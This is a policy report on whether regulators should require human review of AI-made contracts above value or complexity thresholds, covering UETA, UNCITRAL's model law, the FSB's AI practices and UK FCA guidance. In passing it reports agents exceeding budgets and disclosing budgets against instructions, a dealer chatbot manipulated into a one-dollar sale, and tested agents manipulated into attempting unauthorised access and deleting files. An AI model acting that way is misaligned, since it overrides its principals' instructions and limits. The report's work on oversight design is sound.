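# Human review thresholds for AI-generated contracts in finance, insurance and healthcare

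## AI-made contracts and the proposal to require human review

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to draft contracts, negotiate them and sometimes accept them without any person reading the result. An agreement made in any of these ways is an AI-generated contract, and it usually binds the company or person who used the system, much as if an employee had signed it. Software can also repeat one mistake across thousands of customers before anyone complains. One possible response is a review threshold, a limit set in a rule or by a firm, above which a person must review an agreement or transaction.

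Banks have long used such thresholds internally. A branch lender can approve a small loan alone but has to refer a large one to someone senior. The lender has an authority limit, which is the largest commitment a person, firm or system may make without referring it upwards. The proposal would apply this practice to AI systems in finance, insurance and healthcare, with a regulator setting the limit. Its effect would depend first on what the AI system did to the contract.

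### Drafting, negotiating and concluding

An AI system that only drafts contracts leaves the decision with people. *Regulating AI-powered consumer contracts* (Lombardi, 2026) gives the example of British insurers whose software writes terms in real time from a customer's data and risk score. It cites only a general article on AI and human rights for this, which is weak evidence of how common the practice is. Such software can also do more than draft. If the customer clicks "accept" and nobody at the insurer ever looks at the wording, the insurer has entered the contract without human involvement.

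An AI system has more discretion when it negotiates a contract. Well-documented cases from healthcare are scarce, so the following example is hypothetical. A hospital uses an AI agent, meaning an AI system that plans and takes actions with little human input, to buy surgical gloves. The agent negotiates price, volume and delivery dates with the supplier's agent, and a procurement manager signs the resulting contract. The manager sees the final terms but not any better ones the agent may have given up. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes an experiment that supports this concern, in which AI agents shopped for a mobile phone. The agents paid well over the user's maximum budget about 10% of the time, and closer to 20% of the time when the budget was mid-range. They also routinely disclosed the budget to the other side, against instructions.

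When software concludes a contract, no person reviews the terms before they become binding. The best-known example is a Singapore case between the cryptocurrency platform Quoine and B2C2, a trader on the platform. A technical fault cut Quoine off from outside price data, and B2C2's software began quoting a fallback price its programmer had set in advance. Other traders' accounts faced margin calls (demands for more collateral), and their software sold at the best price on the platform, which was B2C2's. B2C2 received millions of dollars' worth of bitcoin at 250 times the market rate. Quoine cancelled the trades, arguing that human traders would have recognised the price as a mistake. Gilbert + Tobin recount that the courts rejected this argument. Because the programs were deterministic (the same input always gave the same output) and had worked as programmed, the courts looked to the programmer's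 knowledge.

B2C2's software was not an AI agent in the current sense, but the case is a close analogy. A rule requiring human review of every trade far from the last market price would probably have caught these trades, while a rule based only on the size of each trade might have missed them.

### Why a contract binds when nobody has read it

American law allowed contracts to be formed without human review before modern AI existed. The main text is the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for states to enact. Every state except New York has enacted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. Under the Act, an "electronic agent" is any program or automated means that a person uses to start an action, or respond to a record, without an individual's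 review. Section 14 allows two electronic agents to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms. The Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* enacts the same wording as binding state law.

The commissioners say in their official comments that the intention a contract needs comes from programming and using the machine, even though the machine itself has none. They give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts within preset limits and a supplier whose computer confirms the order. The order counts as the carmaker's own act, just as if an employee had typed it. The commissioners also foresaw programs that could learn from experience and rewrite their own instructions, and left the courts to decide how those fit the definition.

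Scholars disagree about how far this reasoning extends. Lauren Scholz, whom Gilbert + Tobin quote, argues that vague instructions to an algorithm cannot supply the intent that a promise requires. She would treat the algorithm as a "constructive agent" of the company, so that agency law governs what the company owes even though the software is not a legal person. Oliver finds this needlessly complicated and argues that anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts has made an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. Human review would settle the question for any contract it covered, even if the reviewer found nothing wrong, because someone on the company's side would plainly have meant to accept the terms.

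The Act does contain one rule that comes near to human review. Section 10(2) protects an individual who makes an error while dealing with another person's electronic agent. Suppose a shopper types 1,000 instead of 100 on a retailer's website, and the site gives no chance to prevent or correct the slip. The shopper can escape the order by:

- telling the retailer promptly, on learning of the error, that the order was unintended;
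- taking reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroying them if the retailer asks;
- not having used the goods or received any benefit from them.

If the site shows a confirmation screen first, the shopper loses this right and can rely only on the ordinary law of mistake. The parties cannot contract out of the rule. Sellers therefore have a reason to add a review step to the sale, but the customer does the reviewing, and the rule is the same for orders of any size.

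Section 10(2) covers less than recent commentary suggests. In *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, a series of posts for Stanford's CodeX centre, Stern and Greenwood imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one, and treat the section as a way for the customer to reverse the purchase. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* takes a similar view. But the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws wrote in its comment that the paragraph "applies only to errors made by individuals". An error by the electronic agent is a system error, and unless the parties had agreed on a security procedure that would have caught it, the general law of mistake determines who bears the loss. It is debatable whether a shopping assistant is the agent of the customer or of the company running it, but in either case the machine placed the order, so section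 10(2) does not apply.

Relief is much harder to get under the law of mistake. Stern and Greenwood set out the usual American test for a mistake by one party. The mistake must concern a basic assumption behind the contract and materially hurt the party who made it, and that party must not bear the risk of it. In addition, either the other side must have known or had reason to know of the mistake, or enforcing the contract must be unconscionable. They give the example of an agent that books a trip to Paris, France, for a customer whose conference is in Paris, Texas. A French hotel would normally have no reason to suspect a mistake. A court might well hold that people who use software to shop for them accept the risk of its errors. That argument would be stronger against a bank or a hospital, which knows the technology better than a traveler does.

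International law has moved in the same direction. In July 2024 the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting, which states may enact in whole or in part. Article 5 stops a court from refusing to enforce a contract "on the sole ground that no natural person reviewed" the steps that formed it. Article 7 attributes an automated system's actions by whatever procedure the parties have agreed or, if there is none, to the person who uses the system for that purpose. This applies even when the outcome is surprising. Under article 8, which is optional, the other party cannot rely on an action that the system's user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Gilbert + Tobin mention a man who talked a General Motors dealer's chatbot into selling him a new car for one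 dollar. Article 8 would very probably prevent him from relying on that sale. A counterparty who accepts a plausible deal in good faith would still keep it, even if it was a poor deal for the system's user.

The Model Law does not require human oversight, but it leaves room for other laws to do so. In the guide published with the law, UNCITRAL (2025) names consumer protection law and financial market regulation among the rules that may limit, prohibit or otherwise regulate automated contracting. It also warns against "dual regimes", in which a contract faces different legal requirements depending on whether a person took part. A review threshold that applied only to AI-generated contracts would be a kind of dual regime. UNCITRAL makes an exception for requirements based on grounds specific to automated systems, so a regulator would need to identify something these systems do that people do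 not, such as producing unpredictable terms at great speed.

A regulator would also have to decide what happens to a contract made without a required review. If the contract is void, the customer or supplier on the other side suffers for the firm's breach. If it stands and the firm pays a fine, any bad terms stay in force. Article 5 does not settle this, because it lets other laws regulate automated systems and deny validity on other grounds. Under Article 10, however, a firm cannot escape the consequences of breaking a rule merely because an automated system broke it.

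### What the proposal would require

Under the proposal, an employee of the bank, insurer or healthcare provider would review an AI-made contract before it becomes binding or money moves (prior approval), not in a later audit. The reviewer would have the power to refuse the deal. The requirement would apply to contracts above a set sum or with certain listed features. The regulator that already supervises the firm would write and enforce the rule, so a banking supervisor would set the threshold for lenders and an insurance supervisor would set it for insurers.

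The proposal to require human review would place the greatest burden on contracts that two AI systems conclude automatically, which have no other human check. Firms built this process to run without a person, and adding a reviewer would remove much of its speed, since the systems can conclude a contract in a fraction of a second. The burden would be lighter where AI drafts a contract and a manager signs it, because the rule would mostly require the manager to read carefully what they were going to sign anyway.

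It is difficult to find anyone who has made the proposal in this complete form. Lombardi comes close. He wants human oversight, independent audits and rules led by existing regulators, and he thinks scrutiny should rise with risk, so that mortgage decisions are closely regulated but software that fills in a postal address is not. When an AI system proposes terms or declines a loan, he writes, a human official should be able to review and override the result before it is final. However, this would allow review without requiring it, and Lombardi does not specify a sum of money or a list of complex features that would trigger it.

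He does report that some firms use "confidence thresholds", under which the system passes a case to a person when its confidence falls below a set level. This is a kind of review threshold, but it depends on the system's confidence and not on the stakes, so a very large contract would get no human review if the system were confident but wrong about it.

Stern and Greenwood instead advise companies that offer shopping agents to let customers review and correct a transaction before it becomes final. They also ask whether any agent's purchase should count as final before the user has had that chance, and how long the user should get. Their rule covers both small and large purchases, and regulators become involved only afterwards, when a state attorney general investigates unfair practices. In *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, Rodríguez de las Heras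 Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting private contract terms for companies. They are preparing the terms for the European Law Institute, which has not yet approved them.

Firms have gone further than the scholars in setting thresholds. The Future of Privacy Forum lists purchase size limits, confirmation prompts and alerts among the safeguards that providers of shopping agents and others already use. A purchase size limit is a private threshold, which the firm sets and can change.

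No law in force appears to set a value or complexity threshold specifically for AI-generated contracts. The closest official text is guidance from the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, on approval limits for AI agents' transactions. Other rules require human review of particular automated decisions, or set monetary thresholds for property appraisals, payments and trades whether or not AI is involved. As models for the proposal or analogies to it, these texts offer only indirect evidence of how a threshold for AI-generated contracts would work.

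### Where to draw the line

A value threshold is a review threshold stated in money. It is appealing because a computer, or an inspector checking afterwards, can apply it without judgement, but it still needs a definition of value. An insurance policy might cost the customer £600 a year and expose the insurer to a claim of £1 million, so whether it exceeds a £10,000 threshold depends on which figure counts. An agent might also split a £120,000 purchase into three £40,000 orders, each below a £50,000 threshold, even if nobody intended to avoid the rule. Aggregation addresses this by adding related agreements together before comparing them with the threshold, but it requires a rule about which agreements are related.

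A complexity threshold requires human review when an agreement has certain features, such as unusual terms or an atypical asset. It could catch agreements that are dangerous for reasons largely unrelated to price, such as a cheap contract with an unlimited indemnity or a hospital form in which a patient gives up the right to sue. However, somebody has to notice the feature. If the system that wrote the contract also decides whether it is unusual, it can miss the same problem in both the drafting and the check. A fixed list of features is safer in this respect, though it will miss any feature that nobody thought to include.

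Both kinds of threshold apply only when there is a contract to review. Much of the harm people fear from AI in these sectors comes from refusals, such as a declined loan or a rejected insurance claim. A declined loan produces no agreement, so a threshold for new agreements can't catch it. A decision-type trigger, which requires human review for a kind of decision whatever the sum, works better here. UNCITRAL's guide shows where one might apply. Under the Model Law, an insurer's automated rejection of a claim can have legal effect even though no person looked at it, and a decision-type trigger would require a person to review that rejection. The drawback is the volume of reviews, since a £50 claim gets the same attention as a £50,000 one. Tired reviewers with long queues are also prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

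### Sector regulators or one general rule

The best argument for letting sector regulators set the threshold for human review is that no single amount would suit every contract. A sum that a bank's trading desk commits every few seconds could ruin a household. In healthcare, the worst outcome of a bad agreement may be a delayed operation, which is hard to value in money. Supervisors of banks and insurers can also examine a firm's records and already know how it limits the authority of its staff, so setting a limit for an AI system would extend a practice they understand. A general contract statute has no inspectors and is enforced through lawsuits, usually long after the contract has caused harm.

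Lombardi favours building AI rules into existing institutions rather than writing a separate code, and he cites the British government's preference for regulator-led frameworks. Supervisors can often revise a threshold by changing a rule or guidance, while a threshold set in statute tends to stay the same despite inflation and changes in the technology.

The main argument against setting separate review thresholds for each sector is that they could fragment regulation further. Lombardi describes sector-by-sector regulation in the United States, where a company using AI in consumer contracts already has to work through general consumer protection law, credit reporting rules and housing discrimination law, with no single regulator in charge. Review thresholds could add another layer. A clinic that leases a scanner in a package with a loan and an insurance policy might face three thresholds,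 set by three authorities that each measure value differently. Firms would also have a reason to route agreements through the sector with the highest threshold.

Regulators could ease much of this difficulty by agreeing on common definitions and each setting their own monetary thresholds. This would not help with companies that no sector regulator supervises, and the shopping agent that orders 100 mugs may well belong to such a company.

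## The Financial Stability Board's approval limits for AI agents' transactions

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a forum in which finance ministries, central banks and regulators from the major economies coordinate their policies on banks, insurers and markets. The G20 governments set it up in 2009, after the global financial crisis. It cannot fine banks and its decisions have no legal force, but its recommendations matter because many of its members write the binding rules in their own countries.

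In June 2026 the FSB asked for comments on 12 draft practices for financial firms that use AI. In the consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), the FSB calls the list a "menu" and says it does not intend to set an international standard. A firm can choose the practices that suit its size and the risks of its AI systems, but must still obey local law.

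The tenth practice, on human oversight, contains the clause closest to the proposal for review thresholds. The FSB lists "human approval or dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value" among the controls for AI agents that execute financial transactions. Dual authorisation means two people must approve a transaction. The FSB gives no figure, so each firm would choose its own.

### Forms of human oversight

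The clause is part of a longer FSB discussion of how people can supervise AI, which describes six common forms of oversight. They differ in whether anyone sees an agreement before it binds the firm. In the last column of the table, this report applies them to AI-generated contracts, which the FSB does not do.

| Form of oversight | What people do | The FSB's example | Does a person see the contract first? |
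|---|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approve every decision the AI makes | Approving a health insurance claim | Yes, always |
| AI in the loop | Stay in control while AI helps them monitor | Responding to automated alerts | Only if an alert comes in time |
| Human on the loop | Step in periodically or when necessary | Taking over from a chatbot when a customer is frustrated | Only in the cases the system passes on |
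| Human in command | Decide how much autonomy the AI has and set its limits | Overseeing AI agents | Only if those limits require it |
| Kill switch | Stop the system or restrict it | Disabling algorithmic trading | No |
| Contestability | Hear appeals against the AI's decisions | A customer challenging a refused loan | No |

The FSB considers human-in-the-loop oversight suitable where accuracy matters more than speed. It also expects firms to weigh the cost of oversight and the risk and importance of each use of AI.

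A value threshold combines several of these forms. Suppose a bank lets an agent buy office supplies and sets the threshold at £10,000. A person is in the loop for orders above that sum and approves each one. For smaller orders, people are only in command, since they have set the limit and let the agent work within it. The FSB suggests that firms define triggers for moving from one form of oversight to another, but the triggers it mentions are based on performance measures and user requests. It mentions money only in the clause on transactions.

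### What the value clause would cover

The FSB wrote the clause for transactions, "especially with customers' funds", and a transaction is not the same as a contract. Suppose a bank's agent signs a five-year equipment lease at £4,000 a month, committing the bank to £240,000. If the bank's review threshold is £50,000 per payment, no payment will reach it. A person would review the lease only if the bank applied the threshold to the total commitment. The FSB does not say which figure a firm should use, or whether it should add related transactions together.

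Two other controls appear alongside the value clause. The first is an audit trail of everything the agent has bought, sold or paid. The second denies the agent direct access to payment systems, so a person has to carry out every payment, however small. This is stricter than a value threshold, but a firm that adopted it might still want a threshold to decide which payments need a second person.

The FSB also suggests defining actions that an agent may never take and actions that need a person's approval. Its two examples of actions that need approval are high-risk actions and steps outside the scope that people originally gave the agent. The second resembles a complexity threshold. If a bank tells an agent to renew its software licences and the agent proposes a contract with a new supplier, the agent has left its scope, and the contract should need a person's approval even if it costs only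 £500. As with other complexity thresholds, the firm could not rely on the agent alone to recognise such a step.

Approval can also become a formality. The FSB considers it a misconception that human involvement ensures effective oversight of AI. It suggests that firms study their reviewers' decisions and investigate anyone who consistently approves an agent's recommendations without changes. However, a careful reviewer would also approve every recommendation from a reliable agent, so a firm would have to recheck some of the approved transactions to find out whether the approvals were justified.

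### A bank where AI drafts and people approve

The FSB's draft includes a case study of lending to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), in which an AI system prepares the paperwork and people make the decision. A medium-sized regional bank built an "AI Approver Assistant" that extracts figures from a borrower's financial documents, writes the narrative part of the credit proposal and helps to identify risks. The FSB reports these results:

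- the system extracted financial data with over 80% accuracy;
- credit approvers rated more than 70% of the generated content as valuable reference material;
- the time needed to produce a preliminary proposal fell from more than a day to 15 minutes;
- the system matched manual review at spotting inconsistent data and possible signs of fraud in all the test cases.

An accuracy of just over 80% leaves the approver with a lot of checking. If the bank measured it figure by figure, which the FSB does not specify, a proposal containing 50 figures could have nearly ten errors. A mistake in the borrower's annual profit could change the decision on the loan. The 15 minutes cover only preparing the proposal, and the FSB does not say how long approvers then spend on it. If they check every number against the original documents, the bank loses some of the time saved. The fraud result is encouraging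 but hard to assess without knowing how many test cases there were.

This bank does not appear to use a review threshold for the assistant's proposals. The FSB describes the tool as support for approvers and mentions no loan size below which the system decides alone. The draft also reports that several banks use older kinds of AI model to approve or decline credit card and car loan applications. Those loans are usually smaller and more standardised than business loans, so a threshold based on value and complexity would produce roughly this pattern. However, the FSB does not say that any of these banks set a threshold, and the difference may instead reflect how long banks have used automated scoring for consumer credit.

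Another case in the draft suggests an alternative to reviewing individual transactions. A large international bank uses an AI agent to find new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every new rule before software applies it to millions of payments a day. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules, and the FSB says it helped cut fraud losses by more than a fifth, year on year, in the first half of the bank's 2026 financial year. A lender could similarly have a person approve standard contract terms and a price range, then let an agent conclude agreements within them. One review would cover thousands of contracts, but a mistake in the approved terms would appear in all of them. An insurer in the draft instead has AI prepare preliminary assessments of individual cases for its underwriters to check.

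### The industry's replies

The consultation closed on 22 July 2026, and the FSB lists more than 120 respondents, including banks, insurers, trade associations, technology companies and private individuals. The financial industry mostly liked the draft because it left decisions to firms. Members of the American Bankers Association found it "directionally sound", according to the *ABA Comment Letter to the Financial Stability Board* (2026). The compliance news service GRIP reports in *Industry bodies broadly approve of FSB responsible AI adoption proposals* that the association and the Institute of International Finance generally support the non-prescriptive approach.

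The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), which represents large banks and other financial firms through three regional trade associations, made the most direct argument against fixed limits. GFMA (2026) asked the FSB to avoid wording that could seem to require human oversight for every use of AI. It argued that for low-risk uses, automated controls and alerts may work as well as manual review and be easier to sustain. It also supported the FSB's decision not to define "materiality" (how important a use of AI is to the firm), because specific thresholds might conflict with flexible guidance. It considered firms best placed to judge materiality themselves.

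That argument bears only indirectly on the value clause, because a materiality threshold would classify whole AI systems, for example by separating a tool that summarises meetings from one that approves mortgages, while a value threshold classifies the individual transactions of a single system. GFMA did not comment on the value clause, but its general objections would still apply to a figure set by regulators. It warned that rigid, technology-specific expectations would soon be obsolete, and that differing national requirements already make it harder for global firms to run one system of AI governance. Approval limits that varied by country could add to that difficulty.

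JPMorgan Chase's reply to *Sound Practices* (2026) is more useful for designing a threshold, because the bank proposed criteria for when an agent must stop. It recommended "escalation boundaries", the points at which an agent should halt, ask for confirmation or hand over to a person. A firm would set them by considering an action's consequences, reversibility and sensitivity, and whom it affects outside the firm. Some actions would be forbidden, and others would need human approval or dual authorisation.

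Reversibility is the most important addition. An agent that moves £5 million between two of a bank's own accounts has probably done little harm, since the bank can move the money back. An agent that pays £20,000 to a fraudster may have lost it for good. A threshold of £100,000 would send the first transaction to a reviewer and let the second through. Contracts also vary in reversibility, since some allow cancellation within 14 days and others commit the firm for ten years.

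JPMorgan Chase opposed a uniform set of controls for all AI agents. It also cautioned that human review may have practical limits where agents interact with other agents, and recommended adding software that checks each action against the agent's authority before it takes effect. Such software could reliably enforce a value threshold because it would hold back a payment even if the agent failed to ask for approval.

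A large bank has an interest in setting its own limits, but it also knows its own systems far better than the FSB does. The industry had a further reason to argue over the text, even though it is voluntary: bank examiners can later ask banks about practices suggested in an FSB report. In a joint letter on the draft, the Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers (2026) predicted that the practices would be "instructive to banking regulators globally".

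### The critics' replies

Better Markets, an American group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, argued in its reply to *Sound Practices* that the document's main weakness was its flexibility. Firms have a commercial reason to move fast, it said, so a menu of practices may end up endorsing whatever they already do. It wanted the FSB to present the practices as a minimum and invite national authorities to turn them into enforceable expectations. It also pointed out that American banking regulators had excluded generative and agentic AI from their revised guidance on model risk in April 2026, which left the newest systems with the least supervision.

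Better Markets strongly endorsed human approval and dual authorisation, because an agent can do harm faster than people can react. It proposed a presumption against full autonomy wherever an agent handles customers' money or makes decisions with legal consequences for consumers. A firm could overcome the presumption with a compelling written justification and suitable controls. Better Markets did not ask for a figure either. The presumption would apply whatever the sum, so it is closer to a decision-type trigger than to a value threshold. Regulators could ease the burden on firms with many small transactions by accepting one justification for a class of them.

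EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, thought the FSB had described good oversight without giving firms a way to prove they had it. The draft calls for meaningful oversight and warns against box-ticking. EthicAI's reply to *Sound Practices* proposed conditions that a firm could show evidence for:

- the firm defines what each reviewer is there to do, such as correcting errors or slowing a process down, before giving them authority;
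- reviewers are independent of commercial targets and suffer no penalty for disagreeing with the system;
- in critical cases, reviewers form their own view before they see the AI's recommendation;
- someone independent challenges the firm's classification of how risky each use of AI is;
- the firm judges its oversight by what happened to customers, and not only by whether reviewers followed the process.

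EthicAI sells assurance services, so it stands to gain from a demand for evidence, but it was right to warn that firms have an incentive to rate a system as less risky than it is to reduce oversight. Firms would have the same incentive to raise a value threshold that they set themselves. If a bank's reviewers can't keep up with orders above £10,000, raising the threshold to £50,000 is cheaper than hiring more reviewers. A regulator could let firms set the figure but require them to justify any increase. EthicAI also recommended approval gates for irreversible actions, a position close to JPMorgan Chase's despite the two companies' different interests.

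A respondent listed as Design Pty quoted the value clause and objected that the FSB had not explained how a firm creates, records and later verifies an approval. Criminals can now imitate an executive's voice or face convincingly, so an approval given over a video call may be worthless. Dual authorisation helps much less if the second approver relies on the first instead of checking the request separately.

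The GFMA, JPMorgan Chase, Better Markets and EthicAI disagreed about how much freedom firms should have, but none proposed a specific monetary limit.

### The final guidance

The FSB published its final report on 15 October 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Express Tribune, *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB strengthened its recommendations on AI agents and called for closer human oversight where risk is higher. It now recommends that firms set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval. The FSB attributed the changes to feedback on its draft, financial firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls.

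The practices remain voluntary. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes them as a flexible framework that firms can adapt to their size, complexity and exposure to risk. It also recounts a case from the final report in which a large life insurer tested AI agents before using them. Testers could manipulate the agents into trying to enter systems without permission, and one agent tried to delete data files. A limit on the value of transactions would not have stopped either action, because neither involved a payment.

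The FSB also dropped a suggestion that firms treat AI agents as "synthetic employees". In the June draft, it had recommended adapting human resources controls to agents as their use increased. EthicAI had called the idea one of the draft's strengths, while GFMA and JPMorgan Chase had argued against it. In the final guidance, the FSB instead tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways, The Express Tribune reports.

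This change weakens the case for copying staff authority limits directly. A bank might let an experienced buyer commit £50,000 because it has watched that person work for years and knows they would query a strange order. The buyer also handles perhaps ten orders a day. An agent with the same limit could place thousands of £49,000 orders, all containing the same misunderstanding, before anyone looked. The bank could still limit the size of each order, but it would also need to cap the agent's total daily commitments.

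It is unclear whether the final guidance kept the clause on transactions "above a certain value". Neither The Express Tribune nor DIGIT mentions the clause in its reporting on that guidance. Under the new wording, a sum of money could serve as a risk-based trigger, but a firm could also rely on other triggers, such as a new supplier or an irreversible payment, and set no monetary limit.

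## The UK approach of firms setting limits and answering for them

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat their customers, leaves each firm to decide what its AI systems may do alone. It holds the firm and its senior managers responsible for the result. The FCA plans no extra regulations for AI and relies on its existing rules, which it keeps general so that firms can adapt to new technology. One bank could let an AI agent sign contracts worth up to £1,000 without a person's approval, and another could allow £100,000, provided each could justify its limit.

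UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, argued against introducing more rules or guidance on AI agents too soon. It wanted any new expectations to be proportionate and to address specific uncertainties. A review threshold might meet both criteria if it covered only the transactions most likely to cause serious harm.

### The November 2026 guidance

On 24 November 2026, the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI*, which explains how its rules apply to AI agents. The guidance is for technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms.

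A company needs the FCA's authorisation, in effect a licence, to carry on certain financial activities. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, lists the ones an agent is most likely to perform:

- payment services;
- financial promotions;
- authorised information services;
- credit broking or intermediation;
- financial advice.

The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that go beyond giving information and start to move money, arrange borrowing or make investments. A chatbot that explains how mortgages work may not need authorisation, but it may need it once it can apply for a mortgage. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) points out that companies may have to reassess a product as they add functions. Calling a business a technology provider does not change whether it needs authorisation, because Parliament decides which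 activities require it.

This test depends on what the agent does, not on the sum involved, so it resembles a decision-type trigger. However, it leads to a check on the company before it enters the market, and the FCA does not review the contracts the agent later makes.

Once a firm is authorised, the Consumer Duty applies to its dealings with retail customers. The firm must avoid causing foreseeable harm, give customers the information they need and help them pursue their financial objectives. A lender whose agent steered people towards an expensive loan when they qualified for a cheaper one would probably breach the Duty, even if each loan was small.

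The senior managers regime also requires each firm to assign its main areas of business to named managers, who are personally responsible for taking "reasonable steps" to prevent rule breaches in those areas. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports the FCA's reminder that these obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when it uses agents. Albu adds that this applies even if another company supplied the system. The firm has to show that it understands how much autonomy an agent has, what risks it creates and which controls would contain them, including under stress. A value threshold could be one of those controls, but neither Albu nor Business Quarter reports any sum above which the FCA expects a person to approve a transaction.

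Firms must also prepare for agents that work for their customers. According to Albu, a firm should work out how to tell when it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent is allowed to do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs, and what liabilities it would take on if it did. A bank might set its own threshold, for example by accepting an agent's payments up to £500 and asking the customer to confirm anything larger.

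### Limits that customers set

The FCA has published separate guidance for consumers on how to give an agent authority. According to Business Quarter, the options include approving each transaction and letting the agent act within preset limits. In both cases, the customer does the work that an employee would do under the proposal for review thresholds.

The law firm Pinsent Masons suggests that regulators might treat such a limit as the initial authorisation. If a user gives an agent a £100 budget, the question for each purchase would be whether the agent stayed within it. A budget is stricter than a review threshold, since an agent with a £100 budget may not spend £150 at all, while one with a £100 review threshold may ask for permission. A product could use both, letting the agent spend up to £100 alone and up to £500 with approval.

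Money is often the wrong measure for a customer's limit. Insurance News gives the example of an agent that compares policies and switches the customer to a better one within agreed limits. If the only limit is the price, the agent could choose a cheaper policy that excludes flood damage, and a customer living beside a river might not find out until their house floods. The customer would also need a limit on the terms, such as an instruction to ask before accepting any new exclusion.

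The FCA gave firms more practical help in October 2026 with *AI in financial services* (2026), a collection of good and poor practice drawn from supervision, talks with industry and two testing programmes, AI Live Testing and the Supercharged Sandbox. The FCA had said beforehand that it would cover questions such as how firms test models, monitor outcomes, explain decisions and treat vulnerable customers fairly. O'Hanlon (2026), in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, reports the FCA's view that agents need clear limits to protect consumers. The examples are not binding, but a manager who ignored them would probably find it harder to prove they had taken reasonable steps.

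### Joint work by the UK regulators

The FCA shares responsibility for agents with three other regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF): the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the communications regulator Ofcom, and the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. Their joint paper, *The Future of Agentic AI*, published on 31 March 2026, does not set policy, as PPC Land's *UK regulators warn agentic AI is already here* notes. But the four regulators agree that existing law covers agents, Financial Institutions News reports. The DRCF has since issued a statement on personal AI agents.

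Under existing law, a firm can still answer to several regulators at once. The law firm Ashurst gives the example of a payment agent that commits fraud using personal data on a streaming platform, which could involve all four regulators. If each set its own review threshold, the company using the agent would face the overlapping limits that critics of sector-by-sector rules fear.

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives guidance to businesses in any sector. It covers agents that do tasks such as handling customer queries or processing refunds. According to Bristows' *AI agents are starting to act for consumers*, the CMA recommends regular human oversight as part of monitoring an agent's performance. A business could follow that advice by checking a sample of refunds every week, without approving any in advance.

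### What the Mills review recommended

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, a senior FCA official, how AI could change retail financial services by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026) drew on 140 written submissions and concluded that the existing framework was sound but would come under strain as agents gained autonomy. Mills had helped build the Consumer Duty, so he was not a neutral judge of it, though most firms and other respondents agreed with him.

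Mills describes five roles for people, from an operator who uses AI as a tool to an observer who monitors an agent acting within agreed limits. The senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty work well in the first three, where a person still makes the decision. They become harder to apply when the person only approves what the AI has prepared. When the person is only an observer, Mills expects firms to struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control or that customers understood what they had agreed to. Consent given once may not be enough for an agent that makes thousands of small decisions over several months.

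His answer comes close to setting a review threshold. He expects firms to automate tasks that are routine and easy to reverse, and sees a need for stronger controls when an action is "high value or material to a customer outcome", though he does not define high value. But he leaves firms to decide whether a person approves the action beforehand, supervises the agent as it works or reviews only exceptions.

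Two of Mills's seven recommendations directly concern limits. He recommends that the FCA monitor firms' move towards autonomous systems and clarify how its rules apply, including what counts as reasonable steps. He also recommends a trusted framework for agents, in which each agent would carry a mandate that other firms could verify. The mandate would record what the agent may do, up to what limits, and how the customer can withdraw permission. Mills would build these standards into the FCA's work on open finance, which lets customers share their financial data between firms, but he warns that agents may spread before this is done.

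Mills was stricter about the regulator's own use of AI. He recommended that the FCA's AI agents do no more than prepare supervisory actions for a person to approve. The FCA decides whether to adopt any of his recommendations. In October 2026 its chief data, information and intelligence officer gave a speech on the subject, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI* (Rusu, 2026). PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026) reports that the planned framework will cover agents' identity and delegated authority, among other things.

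American banking regulators, by contrast, left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from a faulty or misused model. An American bank is still responsible under general law for what its AI agents do, but the guidance sets no limits on them. Mills wanted the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, to extend model risk management to these newer systems. He argued that testing a model once, before use, is not enough when its behaviour can drift. The British approach therefore makes a bank's managers answerable for more, although neither country tells them which contracts a person must read.

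### An agent that arranges a loan

Suppose a customer tells an AI agent to borrow up to £5,000 over three years at no more than 9% a year. The agent mistakenly arranges £8,000 at 14%. If the loan runs its full term, the customer will pay about £1,730 in interest instead of about £690.

Three limits could have prevented this. The last column of the table is an inference from the duties described above, because the UK has no settled rule on who pays when an agent exceeds its authority.

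| Who sets the limit | Example of the limit | Who would probably bear the loss if the agent exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| The customer | Borrow no more than £5,000, at no more than 9% | The agent's provider, if the customer can prove the instruction |
| The agent's provider | Ask the customer before accepting any loan | The provider |
| The lender | Ask the customer to confirm any agent's application above £3,000 | The lender, at least in part |

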